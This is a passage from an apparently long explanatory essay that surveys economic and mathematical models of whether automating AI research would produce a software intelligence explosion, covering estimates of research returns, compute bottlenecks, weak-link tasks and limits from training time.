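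Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for vision and reinforcement learning and added language models, which had the highest central estimate of the three. They then tried a different measure of effort for language models, based on OpenAI's spending on computing power and its number of staff from 2022 to 2025. In continuously compounded terms, computing power grew at 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total effort grew at about 1.15. Dividing their estimate of software efficiency growth, 1.1, by the growth in effort gives an r of about 0.96.

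Some forecasters choose a range by judgement, using these estimates as a guide. Forethought chose roughly 0.5 to 2. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that software progress will keep accelerating for a time after the initial jump.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
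| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | 255 measurements of efficiency and daily counts of tests |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | One growth rate and counts of authors |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | One growth rate and counts of authors |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | One growth rate and counts of authors |
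| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | One growth rate and counts of authors |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision, reinforcement learning, language models | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71, 1.07–3.21 | One growth rate each and counts of papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 0.96 | None given | OpenAI's computing power and staff |
| Forethought | AI software with fixed hardware | None given | 0.5–2 | Judgement, starting from the estimates for software |
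| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Judgement |

The ranges from Erdil and colleagues, and those that Ho and Whitfill derived from papers, are 90% intervals.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they are not independent. Ho worked on both sets of statistical estimates, which share a method and a database of papers. Forethought relied heavily on the computer vision estimate from Erdil and colleagues. If counting publications is a poor way to measure research effort, most of the estimates in the table are wrong in the same direction.

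### What distorts the estimates

Since r compares growth in quality with growth in effort, an estimate of r is too high if it overstates growth in quality or understates growth in effort. Some of the known problems bias estimates upward, and others bias them downward.

Estimates of r based on counts of papers or authors could be too high or too low. Language models use "residual connections", for example, which owe a lot to computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind them. If the missed work grew more slowly than the counted work, the true r is higher than the estimate. Ho and Whitfill think their OpenAI measure may have this problem, because the company draws on academic research and academia has probably grown more slowly. A possible reply is that companies get little from outside ideas that nobody has tried at their scale. A count of papers also misses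 research that companies keep secret. If that research has grown faster than published research, the true r is lower than the estimate.

These proxies may also fail to measure anything relevant. Erdil and colleagues tested this on the US economy, where they had 66 years of data. They could not reject the possibility that the usual measure of research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Effort and productivity had risen so closely together that the 66 data points carried about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would. In chess the effect of effort was statistically significant, but people may also have worked harder on Stockfish when progress looked promising, so the estimate may partly reflect the effect of expected progress on effort. Nobody can run the test in fields with only one growth rate.

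**Growing computing power** probably makes estimates of r too high. AI companies were buying more hardware throughout the period the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large savings in large training runs but relatively small savings in small ones. Forethought adds that each increase in scale may have made new, easy discoveries possible. With hardware fixed, this would stop, and ideas would get harder to find faster than they did in the past. Forethought roughly halves its estimate of r for this reason. How far a shortage of computing power would hold back AI researchers is a separate dispute.

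Using training efficiency in place of running efficiency has an unclear effect. The step from E = kA to an explosion is straightforward if A measures how efficiently a model runs, because doubling that efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. But the estimates for vision and language models measure how efficiently a model can be trained. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable model, which may make each AI researcher better but does not add more of them. The figures for reinforcement learning measure how much experience a system needs in order to learn.

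Chan and colleagues get around this by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It sets the threshold for r. If effective effort instead grows as A^c, the growth rate depends on A^(cλ−β), and progress accelerates only if r is above 1/c. With c at 0.7, r would have to exceed 1.43, so the value of 1.39 in the 17-month example would lead to a slowdown. With c at 1.5, even the chess estimate would lead to an explosion. If one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot, c could be well above 1. But intelligence may have improved much more slowly than training efficiency, which would suggest a lower c. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a separate r for each kind of improvement and finds that in its model both must exceed 1.

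Training efficiency and running efficiency have also grown at different rates. Forethought reports that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, while the cost of running a model of given ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021. The second figure includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so it overstates the contribution of software. But if running efficiency has grown faster for the same research effort, r is higher when measured by running efficiency.

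Leaving out improvements made after initial training makes estimates of r too low. Most of the estimates cover only initial training, but companies then improve a model through further training on specific tasks, better instructions, and software that lets it use tools. Forethought cites an analysis which found that a single technique of this kind often improved a model in particular domains as much as using five times the computing power for training. Forethought thinks these gains could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities not captured by any measure of efficiency might plausibly raise it by another factor of two.

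Forethought raises the statistical estimates to about 1 to 4 to account for the omitted gains, then lowers them to a final range of 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. The geometric midpoint of this range is exactly 1. The adjustments are all guesses, and they are as large as the difference between a clear explosion and a clear fizzle. Someone could expect an explosion or a fizzle depending on whether they accepted only the upward adjustments or only the downward one.

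All these estimates also describe the past. AI software must eventually approach physical limits, and r will then fall below 1, whatever it is now. If those limits are far above the first systems that can do all AI research, software could improve greatly before the acceleration ends. The 17-month example depends on r staying constant while software improves 512-fold.

### When the interval includes 1

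Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for r in computer vision runs from 0.7 to 2.1, which is too wide to determine how fast a takeoff would be. If β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about eight years at the bottom of the interval and about eight months at the top. The interval is still much narrower than anyone could have given beforehand, and it is useful elsewhere, for example to reject many theories of growth.

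Averaging over the interval does not help much, because the result depends on how much probability each part receives, and much of that still comes from the prior. The broad priors that Erdil and colleagues used had a median of 1 for r, which gave acceleration a 50% chance before any data, so they are less neutral than they look. In reinforcement learning, the data raised this chance to a little over 75%, roughly tripling the odds from even to slightly more than 3 to 1.

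The sceptic and the believer introduced at the beginning, who gave an explosion probabilities of 20% and 80%, can apply this factor to the question of whether r is above 1. If they agree with Erdil and colleagues about everything except the overall odds, the sceptic moves from 20% to about 43% and the believer from 80% to about 92%. The sceptic still expects a fizzle and the believer an acceleration, so the conclusion depends on the prior. For linear programming, where the median is 1.08, the evidence would hardly change either estimate.

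Language models are the most relevant field, and their interval for r, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above the threshold of 1. At face value, this evidence multiplies the odds that r is above 1 by at least 19, about as much as the twentyfold evidence in the earlier example, so the sceptic and the believer would agree that r is probably above 1. But the interval assumes that paper counts measure research effort correctly. When Ho and Whitfill measured effort in the same field by OpenAI's computing power and staff, they estimated r at 0.96.

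Sceptics can accept the statistics and still doubt that r is above 1 if they trust the company's figures more than the paper counts. Those who think r is above 1 can reply that the company's figures underestimate it because they leave out academic research. Another year of paper counts would narrow the interval but would not show which measure to use.

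## Limits from computing power and from tasks AI cannot do

OpenAI's computing power and staff both grew fast in the years that Ho and Whitfill studied. In a software intelligence explosion, only the workforce would grow, so more and more AI researchers would share a fixed stock of chips for their experiments. Sceptics expect progress to stall because these researchers could not run enough experiments. A similar argument applies to any research tasks that AI cannot do, because human researchers would be the scarce input.

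### How a fixed input sets a ceiling

Economists study such limits with a production function, a formula that gives the output for each combination of inputs. This debate mostly uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

research output = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or AI. Both equal 1 today. The weight α is the current importance of computing power, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing power, a cost-minimising company will increase its computing power per worker by about 5% if σ is 0.5 and by about 20% if σ is 2.

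Now suppose K stays at 1 while AI labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, which means that σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and output approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this gives:

ceiling = 2^(1/|ρ|)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that at ρ = −0.2, software could never improve more than 32 times as fast as today, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how well they thought. This ceiling is about 100 times today's pace at ρ = −0.15 and less than 2 times at ρ = −1.22. If ρ is 0 or higher, there is no ceiling.

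The shortage of computing power slows research long before output gets near the ceiling. At ρ = −0.2, a thousand times today's labour produces about 10 times today's output, compared with 32 times at ρ = 0. That much labour could be available as soon as AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands. Forethought sees no significant difference between the two values of ρ until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the threefold difference in the pace of research at a thousandfold increase already seems significant.

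The equal weights are also an assumption. If companies minimise their costs, the weight on computing power equals its share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at roughly two-thirds for OpenAI. A weight of two-thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to about 8, while a weight of one-third would raise it to 243.

Fixed computing power slows research even when it puts no ceiling on output. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α). If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, a thousandfold increase in labour raises output only tenfold. Research effort then grows as the cube root of software quality, and progress accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 3. Ho and Whitfill make the same point by dividing r by about three, which brings it below the usual threshold of 1. Of the central estimates of r given above, only the one for SAT solvers is above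 3.

### Evidence from factories and whole economies

Epoch AI quantified the objection using a figure from manufacturing. Economists had estimated that σ between labour and capital in US factories was about 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Epoch AI presented this as one example, since nobody had a good estimate for AI research.

Forethought replied with a wider range for ρ that it had heard second-hand, from −1.2 to −0.15, which is equivalent to a σ of 0.45 to 0.87. The range probably comes from *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that they differ mainly because economists model technological change differently.

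Other economists disagree with this range. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average σ of 0.9. Correcting for publication bias and two methodological problems reduced it to 0.3. With equal weights, a σ of 0.9 implies a ceiling of 512, while a σ of 0.3 implies a ceiling of 1.3.

The table shows the ceiling each value implies and how much software progress that ceiling would allow in one year. The last column uses the growth equation with λ and β both equal to 1, a current doubling time of 4.5 months, equal weights, and an unlimited supply of AI labour from the first day.

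| Source of the value | σ | ρ | Ceiling on research output | One year's progress, in months at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected average | 0.30 | −2.33 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Bottom of the quoted range | 0.45 | −1.22 | 1.8 | 9 |
| US factories | 0.71 | −0.40 | 5.7 | 16 |
| Example above | 0.83 | −0.20 | 32 | 27 |
| Top of the quoted range | 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 | 34 |
| Gechert and colleagues, uncorrected average | 0.90 | −0.11 | 512 | 44 |
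| No ceiling | 1 or more | 0 or more | None | Unlimited |

At the bottom of the quoted range, even unlimited AI labour could not maintain today's pace, which depends on companies buying more chips every year. At the top, almost three years of progress would happen in one, which is roughly a fast takeoff. A ceiling therefore stops the acceleration from sustaining itself but does not rule out a fast takeoff.

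Studies of factories may be a poor guide to AI research. Forethought points out that the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold in typical studies, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, but not of having smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one.

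Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks. But finding out which new methods work may require experiments, in which case the supply of chips would limit the reorganisation too.

Forethought's case for a high σ relies most on a judgement about how much abundant AI labour could speed up research. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with such labour, such as designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early, Forethought judges a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. It therefore considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely. This reverses the original argument, which derived the maximum speed from ρ. By the same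 method, a sceptic who thinks research could go at most five times as fast would conclude that ρ is about −0.43. Forethought accepts that sceptics could argue this way. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could achieve, within a year, gains equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ using data from AI companies. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest combination of staff and computing power for the research it wanted to do. Under this assumption, σ is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing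 power.

The first version of the model treats computing power as a direct input to research. It gives an elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour can easily replace computing power, so limited computing power puts no ceiling on research progress. As computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it. They would have spent a smaller share if the two were hard to substitute.

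The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Its compute input is therefore the number of such experiments a company can afford, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, as they would if nothing could replace the experiments.

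Both versions account for the same spending but lead to opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could cause an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires r to exceed 1, which is the familiar condition.

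The data are weakest where the two versions differ. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on it as on training compute, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

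The fixed ratio also weakens an argument for the second version. Whitfill and Wu note that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, yet σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. But they calculate research compute by dividing training compute by three. Once they control for training compute, only the number of staff is left to explain, so a large change in σ is less surprising.

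The contrast between the two versions held in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, including one that used only DeepMind, whose wage data were best, and one that used local wages to correct for other influences on companies' choices. The first version's estimates were less stable than the second's. With data from 2020 onwards, the first version gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, too large to rule out values below 1. With a different calculation of compute prices, it gave 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold of 1 and would imply a ceiling, though a high one of over 300 with equal weights.

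### Cheaper and smaller experiments

Better software could supply the missing experiments. When its efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Research output then doubles at any value of σ, so a σ below 1 no longer creates a ceiling. Forethought thinks this removes the basis of the original objection, which assumed that one essential input stays fixed.

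Sceptics can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the frontier. If a company uses every gain in efficiency to train a more capable model, and its experiments must grow to match, it can run no more of them than before. Forethought replies that software kept improving over the past decade even as the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. That number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power.

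That history shows that a shortage of near-frontier experiments was not holding research back during that decade. Researchers may have been the scarcer input then, in which case losing some experiments would have slowed research very little. Experiments could still become the scarce input once there are a thousand times as many researchers.

Researchers could also learn more from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of frontier scale reliably predict results at full scale, a company can run a thousand experiments with the computing power needed for one at full scale. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an explosion. A new technique that cut the computing power needed for experiments to a tenth would raise the ceiling on research tenfold, which could make a takeoff much faster, but would not remove the ceiling. For that, researchers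 would have to keep learning from experiments at ever smaller fractions of frontier scale.

Researchers already use very small models to predict some results. But small tests would have understated the value of the transformer, which saves the most computing power in large training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They read the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but say it is unclear whether experiments must grow that much.

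### Tasks that stay human

Work that AI cannot do can also limit growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) treat AI as a further stage of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. In their model, the remaining tasks can hold back growth, but growth can still explode if AI does all the work of producing both goods and ideas. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, although people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

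Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". They set σ between tasks at 0.3, partly because of the corrected average from Gechert and colleagues. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

With s equal to one half, this ceiling is the same as the one from fixed computing power. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 1%. If machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20%. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple.

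Jones and Tonetti support a low σ by noting that a computer chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This fall would be expected if σ is below 1, because when an input becomes abundant but cannot replace the others, its price falls faster than its quantity grows.

The same reasoning can give very different ceilings for AI research, depending on whether people can move to the tasks AI cannot do. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at 95% of research tasks, all tasks are equally important, and σ is 0.3. If only the people already doing the other 5% work on those tasks, output rises 3.6-fold. If everyone who did the automated tasks moves to the remaining ones and is just as good at them, each remaining task has 20 times as many people, and output rises 72-fold.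 A company would be near the second figure if all its engineers could take over the work of choosing research directions, and nearer the first if only a few people had the judgement for it.

### When automation outruns its bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti also simulated ongoing automation, in which new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and this speeds up the search for ideas. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across US business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and eventually do every task, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060.

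In the slower scenario, economic growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks are never automated. Forecasters could not use growth data to tell which future they were in until long after they needed to know.

The simulations also depend on how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across US business. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

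Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. The expected speed of automation matters too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, but forecasts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to happen earlier.

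*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose discoveries help one another. Advances in software and chips, for example, can each speed up research on the other. Higher economic output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The model lets hardware improve, so a fixed stock of chips does not limit growth, but this also means it does not describe an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

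Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The ceiling in the 72-fold example helps explain why, since it rises as the human share of the work shrinks. Each time that share halves, research output can rise about 2.7-fold, even with σ at 0.3. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people did 67% of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so the human share halved about every 40 years. If the human share of AI research halved every six months instead, research output could grow about sevenfold a year despite the same bottlenecks, provided there was enough computing power.

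AI research could be automated much faster than the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti's model uses a single process of automation for goods and ideas, so research in the model cannot be fully automated until machines can also do jobs such as rewiring old buildings and looking after patients with dementia. Chan and colleagues think AI may take over AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success. However, they know of no data on which AI research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

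## The choice of equation and the time each round takes

A forecaster could know every number in the growth equation exactly and still be wrong about takeoff, because the form of the equation is itself an assumption. In it, the speed of progress is a power of software quality, and every improvement is used as soon as someone discovers it. Ord works out what changes without these two assumptions.

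### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the growth equation becomes:

dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent, 1+λ−β, is 1.39 with Chan and colleagues' values. (Their r is also about 1.39, but only because their β is close to 1.) When the exponent is above 1, each doubling of quality takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, 24% in their example. The times for infinitely many doublings then add up to a finite total, so A reaches infinity on a definite date. This happens with a power law whenever growth is faster than exponential.

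Ord's counterexample is:

dA/dt = A × log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount with every doubling of A. The doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but A is finite on every date because the sum of these fractions has no upper limit.

The general test is a sum of times. If quality grows at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb to infinity takes:

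∫ dA/f(A), from today's A to infinity

A reaches infinity in finite time only if this integral is finite, which it is for A^1.39 but not for A log A. A rising growth rate is therefore not enough to make A infinite in finite time. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but never reach infinity.

Ord suggests that progress could follow A log A if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Economists already regard exactly exponential growth as a freak case because it needs an exponent of exactly 1, and A log A grows only slightly faster than A. But that is a reason to dismiss A log A only if growth is assumed to follow a power law. Kurzweil preferred the A log A form, partly because he found it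 hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord still considers it a narrow possibility, since ideas that get harder to find could easily make growth depart from this form.

Early data would hardly distinguish the two forms. In the example where nine doublings take 17 months under the power law, an A log A equation can be chosen so that the first two doublings also take 4.5 and 3.4 months. After three doublings, the two equations differ by about five days. The power law reaches infinity at 19 months, when the A log A equation gives only a 170-fold improvement. But the A log A equation completes its ninth doubling after 21 months, and the last 12 of those months still contain about two and a half years of progress at today's pace. In this example, the choice of equation makes little difference to whether there is a fast takeoff, even though it determines whether improvement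 becomes infinite.

Whether AI progress is faster than exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so a chess program that gains Elo points at a steady rate is improving exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale usually doesn't affect whether progress reaches infinity, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Ord makes an exception for narrow measures such as METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. This could become infinite just because AI stopped making mistakes on one kind of computer task, even if it still learned slowly or lacked creativity.

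### Rounds of improvement

The second assumption, that improvements take effect at once, matters more. A new AI system contributes to research only after its predecessor has helped design it and a company has trained it and put it to work. Ord calls the time these steps take the generation time.

If every round takes three months, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity by then, however large the gains are. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. With f(A) = A², for example, A reaches infinity in finite time under the continuous equation, but with these rounds it grows faster than exponentially and stays finite at every date.

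Let T_n be the length of the nth round and ΔA_n the gain it brings. Ord's theorem states that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit. In symbols:

ΣT_n converges and ΣΔA_n diverges to +∞

A process must meet both conditions to reach infinity, however strongly it meets one of them. To put a time scale on Ord's two extreme cases, let A start at 1 and the first round take a year. In one process, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The second process reaches infinity after about a century, but the first never does, because its round times add up without limit. Yet after a little over two years, A has more than 600 digits in the first process, while in the second its value is only about 3. Whether a model contains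 an infinity can therefore be a very poor guide to how fast A grows.

Falling doubling times do not meet the theorem's condition either. If each generation of AI improves on the last by a larger factor than the one before did, the doubling time can fall towards zero while every generation still takes three months.

### A minimum length for each round

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the best-known way for rounds to shrink in 1985. In his example, AI improves the chips it runs on, and the arithmetic is the same as in Yudkowsky's later "speed explosion". Each round doubles computing speed and so halves the length of the next:

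2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Both of Ord's conditions hold, and computing speed reaches infinity at year 4. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed need not grow exponentially from one generation to the next. It still reaches infinity in finite time if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but such changes are a small part of what makes AI better, and the gains would probably run out if the model itself stayed the same. Better training methods take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

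If each of Solomonoff's rounds must take at least three months, the first four take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later round takes three months. Computing speed then improves 32-fold by year 4 and 512-fold by year 5, but never becomes infinite. The table shows the results for other minimum times.

| Shortest possible round | Improvement by year 4 | Improvement by year 5 | Progress during the fifth year, in years at the starting pace |
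|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | – | – |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 262,144-fold | 24 |
| 3 months | 32-fold | 512-fold | 8 |
| 6 months | 16-fold | 64-fold | 4 |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 16-fold | 2 |

With a three-month floor, eight years of progress happen in the fifth year. That is a fast takeoff by any reasonable reading of "several years", and so is the six-month case. The objection that nothing physical becomes infinite rules out the first row of the table but not the next three. Ruling out a fast takeoff in this example requires a floor of about a year and no more than one doubling per round.

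If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum time, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have three phases. Growth speeds up while automation shortens the rounds, settles into a new and much faster exponential once they reach the minimum, and levels off as AI approaches some limit. He adds that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve doesn't change, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

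### How long training takes

The most important slow step seems to be training a new model, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In data on 38 leading language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew about 40% a year. It expected this growth to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months waste money.

The reason for this limit suggests that runs would get shorter if progress sped up. A company that starts a run later has better algorithms and chips but less time to use them before the release date. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, the best length for a run is 1/g. Epoch AI's figures, a threefold gain a year from algorithms and a 1.35-fold gain a year from hardware, make g about 1.4 a year and the best length about 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length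 would be just over a month, though a shorter run on the same chips also means less training.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of software progress. Forethought's median estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company must also halve its training time, which it can do by using one further doubling of training efficiency to train faster instead of to train a smarter model. Five doublings become six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a more explosive scenario, where the pace would otherwise double after a single doubling of software, retraining raises the number to two. In the 17-month example, which lies between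 these two cases, it would raise the number from about 2.6 to 3.6.

This argument assumes that companies shorten their training runs steadily as research speeds up. Forethought also built spreadsheet models in which AI takes over research suddenly, software progress is already about ten times as fast as today, and training runs are still long. The table gives the time until software quality becomes infinite in these models.

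| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | If the first run takes 30 days | If the first run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining now makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, compared with a fifth longer in the gradual case. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or companies can make large gains without retraining. Progress in these spreadsheets still becomes infinite in a finite time because they update the AI continuously, with no minimum time for a round. By Ord's theorem, a minimum would prevent this, but much of the fast growth comes earlier.

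Gains without retraining are the main reason to think the table is too pessimistic. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can improve the same model many times after its initial training, and that better training methods shorten the run needed to reach a given level of ability. They know of no direct evidence on how far either approach can go. However, Forethought assumes in its gradual case that a company can always cut training time by spreading the work over more chips. If some steps have to follow one another, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

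Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into the equation. His model has a reproduction number, R, like the one for an epidemic. It compares how strongly an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly research gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles. The delay, τ, has no effect on this threshold, but it limits the speed. However much effort goes into research, a small improvement cannot amplify at a rate faster than:

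ln(R)/τ

With R at 2, a small lead can grow at most fourfold in a year if the delay is six months, but it could grow 4,096-fold if the delay is one month.

Burtsev assumes rather than measures the six-month delay in his main scenarios. When he varies only the strength of the feedback, the time AI needs to get from a lower threshold of ability to a much higher one ranges from 72 years to less than six months. The fastest transition is shorter than the delay, so it ends before any system above the lower threshold has contributed to research. A long generation time limits how often gains can compound, but not how much one generation can achieve. That depends on the strength of the feedback, which nobody has measured.

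### Research that has to happen in order

Long training runs are one example of work that adding researchers cannot speed up. In the growth equation, λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, but progress can still be arbitrarily fast if there are enough of them. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then build on the results.

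Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. The ceiling depends on technology for dividing work and combining results, such as simulators that run many tests in parallel or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting a lasting acceleration.

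A simple way to add this idea to the growth equation is to suppose that the ceiling limits research from the start and grows as A^p, where p is below 1. The growth rate then depends on A^(pλ−β), and progress accelerates only if p is above 1/r, so an r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. In the 17-month example, p has to exceed 0.72. If p is 0.8, nine doublings take about 30 months. If p is 0.72, they take 40 months, the same as with no acceleration.

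Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments but do not finish any of them sooner. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. AI systems may be much better than people at this, since copies can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a lot in one step, but even a high ceiling could limit progress later if the number of researchers kept growing. He also thinks that copies of one model tend to share biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

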